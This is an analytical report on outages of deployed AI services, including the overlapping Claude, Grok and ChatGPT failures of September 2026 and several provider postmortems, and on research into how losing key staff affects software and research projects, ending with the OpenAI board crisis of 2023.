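Almost none of the evidence comes from smaller organisations, and a short record from one small cluster is little help in estimating how often rare faults occur. Lablup's 504 GPUs ran for about 665,000 GPU-hours in the 55 days. At the rates from Meta and ByteDance, a cluster of that size would average between 0.2 and 0.4 detected cases of silent corruption in that time, so it would most likely record none even if its GPUs were as prone to corruption as those of the largest companies.

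## Outages of deployed AI services: case reports

When a deployed AI service stops, its customers usually know much less about the cause than the provider does. Most providers post short notices on a public status page during an outage. Some later publish a longer report that traces the failure from trigger to repair.

### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

Three competing AI services failed within 80 minutes of each other on 3 September 2026: Anthropic's Claude, SpaceXAI's Grok, and OpenAI's ChatGPT together with its coding tool, Codex. Cursor, a code editor that gives programmers access to several companies' models, also had errors. The table gives the reported times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was seven hours ahead of California.

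| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 13:30 | Grok goes down |
| 13:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 14:17 | Cursor reports errors with Anthropic's models |
| 14:43 | A routing error starts to block ChatGPT and Codex users |
| 15:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 15:25 | Five of the seven affected Claude models are back to normal |
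| 16:16 | The last Claude errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI declares its incident resolved |
| 17:05 | SpaceXAI reports a fix for Grok |

Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduce Anthropic's and OpenAI's notices, and Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) reproduces Cursor's. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* supplies the start times for Claude and Grok, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* supplies the time of Grok's recovery, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) supplies the times of the routing error.

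Other reports give different times, often because journalists confused the start of a fault with its announcement. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the ChatGPT outage started at 14:58, but that is when OpenAI posted its first notice, 15 minutes after the errors began. ITPro says all three outages started at about 13:30, more than an hour too early for OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's ended 40 minutes before the company closed the incident. CircleID says Grok failed first, although its own times put Claude's failure seven minutes earlier.

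ChatGPT's recovery time is less clear. OpenAI said it had fixed the routing error at 15:17, but it did not announce a fix on its status page until 15:50 and kept the incident open for another hour. Xinhua describes two separate periods of errors, but OpenAI's notices show only one incident, so the company may have waited to be sure that the fix worked. Duke University IT's *AI* (2026) did not confirm the recovery until 18:33. All three services were therefore down together for at least 34 minutes and at most 93.

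### Whether the outages had a shared cause

Of the three companies, only SpaceXAI said where its failure happened. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), it blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but did not name them or explain what had failed. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" and named no supplier. OpenAI later marked its incident "Write-up published", but press reports at the time gave only a routing error as the explanation.

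Claude and Grok probably failed for the same reason. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The Memphis outage affected "compute partners", which could easily include Anthropic, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. They started slightly earlier, but this is weak evidence against a link because SpaceXAI may have rounded its start time.

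The recovery times are harder to interpret. Most Claude models were back by 15:25, long before Grok. Anthropic also uses computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it may have moved work away from Memphis, but a separate fault would also explain the difference. Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 because slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to use with its other data centres, so Grok probably ran mainly elsewhere. If Memphis did cause both outages, the failure therefore probably reached beyond Colossus 1. A power supply or network link shared by several Memphis buildings could explain both failures, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed this.

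There is much less reason to connect OpenAI's outage to Memphis. OpenAI described a routing error rather than a shortage of capacity, although the timing fits some users' suggestion that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally.

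Coincidence is possible but would be unusual. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. At those rates, independent outages would overlap for an average of only about three minutes in 90 days if they were equally likely at any hour. But companies tend to change their systems during the working day, when demand is also high, so some overlap is to be expected even without a shared supplier. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* concluded that the evidence supported overlapping outages but not a single common outage. That still seems right for the three services together, even if Claude and Grok shared a cause.

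Many people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, noted that Google never announced an outage. Google acknowledged a narrower problem with newly created API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Some of the other complaints may have come from people using a product built on a different company's model.

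### Why a second provider did not always help

Cursor could offer its users other models when Claude failed, but they still faced disruption. In a notice blaming Anthropic, Cursor warned of failed "Agent turns", steps in which a model edits code or runs commands for the user. International Business Times Australia reports that Cursor also cited the problems with Grok. OpenAI's incident covered ChatGPT and Codex but not the API through which other companies use its models, so those models probably still worked in Cursor. A user who noticed the problem could have switched to one of them, but an automated task that depended on Claude might have stopped partway through.

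Many businesses pay for a second AI provider in case the first one fails. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) pointed out that this does little good when several fail at once. On 3 September, a business that switched from Claude to Grok would have gained at most seven minutes of service, while one that switched to ChatGPT would have had 80 minutes before the routing error began.

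A customer of two AI companies often cannot tell whether both rent machines in the same place. Before 3 September, a business that used Claude with Grok as its backup might have thought it had two independent suppliers. It could have read about the Colossus 1 lease in the news, but could not have found out which Claude models ran there or how quickly Anthropic could move them.

### Faults outside the model

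OpenAI has published reports on several outages in 2026 in which the models themselves were not at fault. On 2 June, according to OpenAI (2026), engineers introduced a new configuration that made one internal service connect to a shared system over and over again. The connections used up capacity that other services needed, and three products failed in different ways:

- Requests to the Responses API, which other companies build into their software, waited longer before a model began to process them.
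- Codex lost contact with the system that counts each customer's requests. It then rejected legitimate requests as if the customers had exceeded their limits.
- ChatGPT users had trouble logging in and continuing conversations, because the services that manage accounts had slowed down.

The Codex error would have been particularly confusing because it normally means that the customer has sent too many requests, so a programmer might have looked for a fault in their own code. OpenAI's engineers disabled the configuration, moved traffic away from the overloaded equipment and temporarily stopped Codex from rejecting requests. Codex recovered in about 50 minutes and the other products in two and a quarter hours. The products looked separate, so a customer could have used one as a backup for another without knowing that both depended on the same system.

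Another configuration change caused an outage on 25 July. OpenAI (2026) reported that the change did not work with the version of an internal service then in use, so the service could not retrieve user data and people could not log in. Engineers restored the old configuration after 51 minutes and tried to block the faulty one, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system, which installs new software and settings automatically. About an hour and a half later, the system installed the faulty configuration again, causing a second outage that lasted 34 minutes.

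On 4 March, a scheduling system ran a large batch of waiting tasks at once, which temporarily reduced the capacity available to run models and caused a half-hour outage (OpenAI, 2026). In another case, a cloud company's maintenance disabled one regional copy of a database that OpenAI used to identify users. OpenAI found that the remaining copies could not handle all the requests. The failures also made the service's cache (a store of recent answers that saves repeated work) less effective, which increased the load further. Engineers solved the problem by sending traffic to other regions.

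### When protection against attacks prolongs an accident

The outage of 23 July lasted nearly seven hours, longer than any of these. OpenAI (2026) traced it to a supplier that provides part of its network and computing infrastructure. The supplier had planned routine maintenance on some network equipment, but its maintenance system mistakenly included additional devices and removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. Requests from ChatGPT, Codex and the API then began to fail.

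OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic to other regions 65 minutes after the outage began. The supplier reversed its change, and the network in the region was working again after about three hours and 40 minutes. Then the supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks activated in several other regions and discarded legitimate traffic. OpenAI had to ask the supplier to disable some of the protection and raise its traffic limits. Service returned to normal three hours after the supplier repaired the original fault.

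OpenAI did not explain what triggered the protection. A sudden shift of traffic between regions, followed by millions of repeated requests, may have looked like an attack. If so, the recovery effort helped cause the second half of the outage. The supplier couldn't safely remove the protection altogether, because real attacks occur, but a company that plans to move all its traffic in an emergency should test whether its suppliers' defences will allow it.

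OpenAI had capacity in other regions, but some of its critical services probably had no adequate backup there in July, since its list of improvements includes extending regional backup to more of them. The company also promised to practise recovering from the loss of a region. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted the outage two days later as the fourth incident in four days, so engineers had little time to make these changes before the next one.

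*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* describes an accident that Cloudflare's engineers mistook for an attack. The outage cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor to a website is a person or a program. A change to database permissions created duplicate entries in the model's list of features. The list grew beyond a fixed limit, and the software that handled customers' traffic crashed when it tried to load the list.

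A new list went out every five minutes. Only part of the database had received the change, so the list was sometimes correct, and the network recovered and then failed again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down at about the same time. This combination led some engineers to suspect a huge denial-of-service attack. Engineers eventually found the oversized list, replaced it with an earlier version and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the outage began.

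ChatGPT and Claude could still produce answers during much of this outage, but many users could not reach them. Website owners can normally use Cloudflare's control panel to bypass Cloudflare and send visitors directly to their own servers. During the outage, most customers could not log in to the control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed.

### Redundant software and a missing address

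A month earlier, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had shown how redundancy can cause a failure. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes the failure of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Software finds the database through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. Amazon ran several independent copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that one could continue if another failed.

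On the night of 19 October, one copy of the automatic system that managed the database's addresses was running unusually slowly while it installed an old set. A second copy installed a newer set and then began cleaning up old ones. Just before it deleted the old set, the slow copy replaced the newer set with it. The second copy then deleted the old set, which was now in use. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the automatic system could not.

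AWS restored the database's address in less than three hours, but the outage continued. The system that starts new virtual servers relied on the database to keep track of physical machines. When the database returned, this system had too much work waiting to catch up, and customers had trouble starting servers until the following afternoon, 14 hours after the first failure. Perplexity, an AI search service, went down that morning, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. Running the same model on more servers in the affected region would not have helped, since all of them relied on the same database.

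### Wrong answers without an outage

A service can also go wrong while every status indicator looks normal. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three software faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Claude ran on processors from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and the faults affected them differently.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. The error at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code,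 Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers with Google's processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong in the answer, so an English reply might contain Thai or Chinese characters. At about the same time, a change to the code that chooses each word exposed an older bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions. The software was meant to choose among the most probable words, but the bug sometimes removed the most probable one from the list.

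These faults resemble silent data corruption, except that the hardware was working correctly. Anthropic's regular tests of the model missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations where users had seen bad answers. Complaints increased after 29 August, but the symptoms varied so much that the engineers did not immediately connect the complaints with the traffic change.

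Once the engineers knew the causes, they could reverse the wrong setting and the code change and correct the routing. The backup versions worked, but they were no use until someone recognised the fault. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, a month after the error began, and needed about two more weeks to install the fix on every platform. A customer with a second AI provider would have had the same difficulty, because they would have needed a reason to distrust the first provider before switching.

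### A fire in a data centre

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries. The fire and the precautionary shutdown stopped 647 government systems. Most were ordinary public services rather than AI systems, but large AI data centres also use batteries to keep servers running during a power cut, so the same accident could happen there.

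The government had copies of much of the data, but not of G-Drive, an online storage service for civil servants. The fire destroyed G-Drive's 858 terabytes, which officials said had been too large to back up elsewhere. Other systems had backups of their data but no second site ready to run them, so they stayed offline for days or weeks while staff rebuilt them on other equipment. A separate backup centre in Gongju was not yet in operation. An AI company that stores copies of its models in another city could have the same problem if it lacks enough processors there to run them.

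### When a supplier withdraws

Customers can also lose an AI service when the supplier withdraws it, and engineers cannot restore it by repairing a fault. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, another code editor. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic had limited computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships.

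Windsurf could still buy some access to Claude through other companies, but not enough for all its users, so it asked some of them to supply their own Anthropic accounts and offered a discount on Google's Gemini. OpenAI's planned acquisition of Windsurf fell through, and Windsurf regained access after Cognition bought it in July. The interruption lasted more than a month, and Windsurf's engineers could not have ended it sooner.

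Cursor now faces a similar loss, with more warning. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intends to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. As the title indicates, the reason is Cursor's new owner, which competes with OpenAI through Grok. Eleven weeks should be long enough to move users to other models and test the results. But Cursor will then depend more on its remaining suppliers, including Anthropic and SpaceX, whose models failed together on 3 September, when OpenAI's probably still worked in Cursor.

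A company can also lose access to a single model while the rest of the supplier's service continues. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a suspension made the model unavailable for about 18 days. In such a case, the customer needs a different model rather than a spare data centre. It needs to have tested that model beforehand with its own instructions and data, because two models may respond quite differently to the same instructions.

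Hidden dependencies are less of a problem here than in the other cases because a company knows whose models it sells, though it may not know what would make the supplier stop providing them. Windsurf's and Cursor's access to models depended on their suppliers' view of who owned them, and neither company could change that view by improving its software.

### What case reports leave out

These cases cannot show how often backups fail. A company that has to move its traffic to another region 100 times in a year, and succeeds 97 times without customers noticing, may publish reports on only the three failures. Near misses are just as hard to find. If engineers at OpenAI stop a faulty configuration before it reaches users, the company has no outage to explain, even if the mistake is the same as the one on 25 July.

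Companies also choose which outages to explain and how much to disclose. SpaceXAI apologised for the Memphis failure without giving its cause. In its report on 23 July, OpenAI blamed an unnamed supplier, so customers cannot check whether their second AI provider uses the same one. It also said that "some users" had errors, but not how many. Anthropic's percentages for misrouted requests are more useful, but they too come from the company responsible for the fault.

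Outside records can correct some of this, but they also contain errors. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its machine-written entry for the September outages, *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), dates them to June 2024 and suggests a link to Microsoft's cloud, which had reported no outage. Complaint counts are also hard to use. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on 3 September, while Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 an hour. The difference probably reflects how many people use each site more than it reflects the outage.

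Most of the reports also give only the technical cause of a failure. OpenAI said that a faulty configuration reached its users on 25 July but did not say who had reviewed it, whether the reviewers had enough time, or whether anyone who knew the older version of the service still worked there. If an experienced engineer's departure contributed to any of these outages, the published reports would probably not include this.

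## Statistical studies of losing key people

Most evidence on the effects of losing key staff comes from statistics on software projects, scientists and inventors. The harm often appears only when the remaining staff have to change or repair the system, as with the missing documentation on ENISA's list.

In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard describe the burden on successors who do not understand the design decisions of a developer who has left. The remaining staff may also lack access. For example, if only the departed developer had the password for releasing new versions, the others can write a fix but cannot release it.

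Some skills are useful only within a particular team. Two engineers who have run many training jobs together learn how to divide the work and when to trust each other's judgement, and neither can use that knowledge with a stranger. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) call this *team-specific capital* in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*.

### Calculating a truck factor

In 1994, a NIST employee posted an imaginary report of Guido van Rossum's death to the mailing list for Python, the programming language van Rossum created. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on one man. Python then had a *truck factor* of one. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it without the knowledge to continue.

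Nobody can measure knowledge directly, so researchers estimate it from the records of who created and changed each file of a program. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, give each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

*F* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, *D* is the number of changes the developer made, and *A* is the number of changes other people made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. Creating a file adds nearly as much to the score as seven later changes. A developer is an "author" of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

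Suppose Ana created a file and changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times and Carla changed it twice.

| Developer | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Share of highest score | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (creator) | 10 | 22 | 5.02 | 87% | Yes |
| Ben | 20 | 12 | 5.75 | 100% | Yes |
| Carla | 2 | 30 | 2.52 | 44% | No |

The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, counts how many files still have an author, and repeats this until fewer than half of them do. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Carla of files 9 and 10. Removing Ana leaves six files with an author, because Ben is also an author of files 5 and 6. Removing Ben as well leaves only Carla's two files with an author, so the truck factor is two. If Ben had not worked on files 5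 and 6, removing Ana would have left only four files with an author, and the truck factor would have been one.

The score changes slowly after someone leaves. If only Ana and Ben had worked on the file in the table, Ben would have had to make 26 changes before Ana stopped counting as an author, even if she had left years earlier. The choice of files affects the truck factor even more. Homebrew is a program that installs other software on Apple computers, and its users had contributed thousands of short installation recipes. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 250 with the recipes included and two without them.

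### How many projects depend on one or two people

Avelino and colleagues calculated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was one for 34% of the projects and two for another 31%. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57, even though the calculation excluded its code for individual devices.

They then asked the developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the program had identified. Of 62 projects with usable replies, 24 agreed, 6 partly agreed and 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already lost their only main author and continued, although one of them had left some problems unsolved for a long time.

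Opinions about a future loss are weak evidence, so Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues studied what happened after real losses in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019). Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects they examined, 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% had a truck factor of two. The shares were lower in the 2016 sample, probably because it left out the smallest projects.

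In 315 projects, or 16%, all the main developers had left at some point. Two thirds of these losses happened in projects with a truck factor of one, which made up slightly more than half of the sample. About one in five of those projects lost their only main developer, while about one in eight of the projects with two or more lost all of them. If each main developer had a one-in-five chance of leaving, independently of the others, a project with two would lose both only about one time in 25. The comparison is rough, because a project's truck factor changes over time, but it suggests that departures often have a common cause, as hardware failures do. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional images, had a truck factor of six and had lost all six people by mid-2015. The organisation that had funded it stopped updating its website in 2014.

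Of the 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new main developer took over. In 86% of these, only one did, so many of the survivors again depended on a single developer. The true survival rate for popular projects may be lower, since the sample left out projects whose owners had already declared them unmaintained. Half of the 187 projects that did not survive still received at least 126 further changes from occasional contributors.

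Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone after a year without a contribution. They found that 18% of main developers had at some point been away for more than a year and then returned, so some of the most recent losses may have been temporary. *Myth* (2024), whose full title disputes that losing core developers is a critical problem, cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more.

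The 2019 study also included a survey of 33 people who had taken over a project. Slightly more than half did so because they were using the software themselves. Among those who answered a question about obstacles, 26% mentioned lack of time and 19% could not get permission to change the main copy of the code, sometimes because the person who could grant it had disappeared.

### Turnover and software defects

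A truck factor describes the loss of a project's most important people, but large projects lose less important people all the time. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Every quarter, they recorded which developers were responsible for which lines of code. They treated a file as abandoned once at least 90% of the developers responsible for it had left.

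Rigby and colleagues then used a method that banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in a bad period. At Avaya, the average loss was 209 on their scale, but in the worst 5% of cases it was above 642 and averaged 797. A manager who planned for the average loss would be badly unprepared if several people with related knowledge left at about the same time. It Will Never Work in Theory's review of the work, *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), expresses doubt that file changes measure knowledge accurately but offers no better measure.

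*Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites research which found that projects with more abandoned code had more defects. In *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues studied whether developer turnover was also linked to bugs. They expected it to cause bugs because leavers take their experience with them and newcomers don't have any yet. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which repeats the analysis with several software tools, the original study compared the turnover in each part of a program with the number of bugs there relative to its size.

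The original study covered five open-source projects. According to *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024), when people left a project altogether, the quality of the parts they had worked on suffered, but when they moved to another part of the same project, there was almost no effect. This is probably because former colleagues can still ask questions of someone who has only moved. Someone who has left the project may also be willing to help. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and found that departures differed in, among other things, whether the person who left remained available.

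These studies cannot show that the departures caused the bugs. Developers may leave because a part of the program is full of bugs and unpleasant to work on. Heavy development may also bring both newcomers and bugs to a part of the program.

### Why sudden deaths are better evidence than resignations

People often resign because a project is going badly, and its output might have fallen even if they had stayed. They may also give notice, hand over their work or take colleagues with them. Comparing output before and after a resignation mixes these effects. A sudden death is usually unrelated to the project's prospects, and nobody can prepare for it, so the death is much more likely to have caused any change in output that follows.

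Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, used this idea to study leading scientists at American medical schools and research institutes. They began with 248 who had died while still active, aged 67 or younger, and dropped 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death. This left 112 scientists with 5,267 coauthors. They matched nearly every coauthor with a scientist who had worked with a leading researcher who was still alive, was at about the same career stage, and had published at a similar rate until the death.

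After the death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cited its journal. Their output of papers written without the dead scientist also fell, but by less. The decline became statistically clear after three to four years, and output never recovered. A dead scientist had an average of 47 coauthors, so their combined loss was roughly the normal output of four coauthors.

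Interrupted projects cannot explain most of this, because the average coauthor had last published with the scientist nine years before the death. Coauthors lost more if they worked on topics closely related to the scientist's, but not if the scientist had good connections to the government agency that funds medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

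Jaravel and colleagues applied the same method to inventors, using American patent and tax records. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger and matched each to a living inventor with the same year of birth and number of patent applications. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches. Before the deaths, the two groups' earnings and patents followed similar trends.

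Eight years after an inventor died, their co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, about $7,000 a year. They also produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The records did not give the cause of death, so some co-inventors may have known that the inventor was ill. But the results were similar when Jaravel and colleagues left out inventors who had ever claimed a tax deduction for high medical costs.

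The decline was larger for co-inventors who had worked closely with the deceased, and much smaller for patents on which the deceased had not been a partner. By examining other inventors at the same employer, Jaravel and colleagues ruled out disruption of the company as the main cause. They found that a partnership became more valuable as two people completed projects together, so a replacement with the same qualifications would not immediately restore that value.

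In Azoulay's study, by contrast, close collaborators did not lose significantly more than occasional ones. The difference may arise because medical scientists often run separate laboratories and exchange ideas, while co-inventors build something together. Engineers who train or operate an AI model probably work more like the co-inventors.

### AI professors who leave universities

Neither study of deaths concerned AI. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left North American universities for better pay and more computing power. They counted 211 full or partial departures between 2004 and 2018, 149 to industry and 62 to found companies. They then examined how the number of graduates who founded AI companies varied across 84 universities with how many professors each had lost and when.

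Universities that lost more tenured professors (by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference) had nearly 5% fewer future AI founders among their graduates. Those founders also raised 20% less early funding, or about $1.66 million. Both effects appeared only for professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated. Gofman and Jin argue that this is because students who arrived after a departure never learned from the professor, while those already enrolled had learned something.

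The professors chose to leave, so something other than lost teaching could explain the result. The affected universities still attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships, which suggests that the best students were not going elsewhere. The number of graduates who founded non-AI technology companies did not fall, as it probably would have if the university or its city had been in general decline. Departures shortly before graduation had no effect, although they should have had the largest effect if professors were hiring their own students. These checks make lost teaching a plausible explanation, though the result is less secure than one based on unexpected deaths.

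Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* reports follow-up research in which professors who kept a university post while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely. An organisation that counts only resignations would miss this kind of loss.

### When a departure helps

A leading scientist's death can benefit the field even though it harms collaborators. In later research, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and a colleague studied the deaths of 452 leading life scientists. Inside Higher Ed reports that collaborators published less, but people who had not previously worked in the field published more, and many of their papers became influential. Overall, the field grew. According to PBS's *Does science advance one funeral at a time*, the researchers attribute this to outsiders' hesitation to challenge a leading figure who is still active.

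Newcomers also help software projects recover. In the 2019 study by Avelino and colleagues, people who had never contributed before the loss helped to rescue 48% of the surviving projects. A departure can also move knowledge to a place where it is more useful. When the 62 AI professors founded companies, industry gained some of the expertise that universities lost. Gofman and Jin found that professors' companies raised twice as much early funding as those of founders with only an undergraduate degree.

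These benefits often go to someone other than the organisation that lost the person. If an AI company's chief researcher leaves, a rival may try an idea the researcher had always dismissed, and the field may advance faster. The company still has to repair the old system. It could also benefit if the researcher had been blocking better ideas internally, but the study of 452 deaths measured whole fields, not the laboratories that had lost their leaders.

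### How far the results apply to AI development

The 41% survival rate is a poor guide to what would happen at an AI company. Anyone can volunteer to maintain an open-source project, but outsiders cannot see a company's private code. However, a company can pay for a replacement. A developer of IPython, a tool for running Python programs, told Avelino and colleagues that the project would hire others if its four main people left. Hiring works less well if very few people have the necessary experience, as may be true of the largest training runs.

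None of these studies measured the truck factor of machine-learning libraries or published models separately. The usual method counts only people who wrote source code, so it would miss much of what matters for a model. A trained model consists mainly of parameters that a program has calculated, and to reproduce or improve it, a team also needs to know how its builders chose the data and which settings failed. If ten people had written the training code but only one knew why the team had excluded half of the data, the calculated truck factor could be five when the true figure was one.

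*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines another problem, code written by AI. A developer who submits such code gets credit for it in the project's records, perhaps without understanding it, so the calculated truck factor may again be too high. But the same AI tools might help a successor understand unfamiliar code, so that a departure would do less damage than before.

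The studies of deaths apply better to research than to keeping a service running. Papers and patents are reasonable measures of progress in developing new models, and there is no obvious reason why AI researchers should depend less on their closest colleagues than other inventors do. The size of the effect is much less certain. A loss that takes three to eight years to develop may matter little to a company that replaces its models every few months. But annual patent counts would not show a two-day outage caused by the absence of the only person with a password.

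Deaths also differ from the departures AI companies usually face. Someone who resigns can still answer a former colleague's questions, which would make the loss smaller than these studies suggest. But that person can also join a competitor and persuade the rest of the team to follow. If the whole team leaves, its members keep the skill they built together, and the company loses all of it at once. Studies of individual deaths cannot measure that loss, because the dead inventor's partners stayed to continue the work.

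## Staff losses at AI organisations: case reports

OpenAI came close to losing almost all its staff in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman as a director, and Brockman then quit. On Sunday night, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told employees that Altman would not return. Efrati reports in *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* that dozens of them then announced they were quitting.

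The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signatories, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, demanded that the remaining directors reinstate Altman and resign.

Ordinary staff turnover does not predict a mass resignation like the one threatened at OpenAI. If 15% of a company's 770 employees leave each year, about two leave in an average week. Forecasting from that average means assuming that employees decide to leave independently, but the threats to resign at OpenAI all came from one dispute.

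### How Microsoft's backup plan affected OpenAI

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had good reason to prepare for a collapse. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

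Nadella testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the day after Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that would have employed Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Microsoft estimated that hiring them could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar.

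Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, and Nadella told the court that this would not disappear if OpenAI failed. But he also wanted to "hang on to the band", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He evidently thought the team had great value beyond the models and code it had produced.

The plan protected Microsoft but made OpenAI's position worse. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Nadella said he had wanted to help the board regain control and to stop recruiters from hiring employees away one by one. Both accounts can be true, since the offer would have kept the team together, but at Microsoft.

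The 747 signatures do not show how many people would have left. The letter was a bargaining tool, and most signatories presumably hoped to stay at OpenAI under Altman. According to The Irish Times, the board was prepared to test whether they would go. The board gave way before the threat was tested, and Altman officially returned on 29 November.

### What the crisis cost OpenAI

The clearest delay was to the GPT Store, an online shop for customised versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to open it in late 2023 but told developers on 30 November to expect it early the next year. The Star's *OpenAI delays launch of online store for custom chatbots* (2023) attributes the delay to the dispute over Altman, citing OpenAI's email, which said that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023) mentions as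 another reason that OpenAI was still improving the custom chatbots in response to customers' comments. The dispute probably contributed to the delay, but no one outside the company can tell how much.

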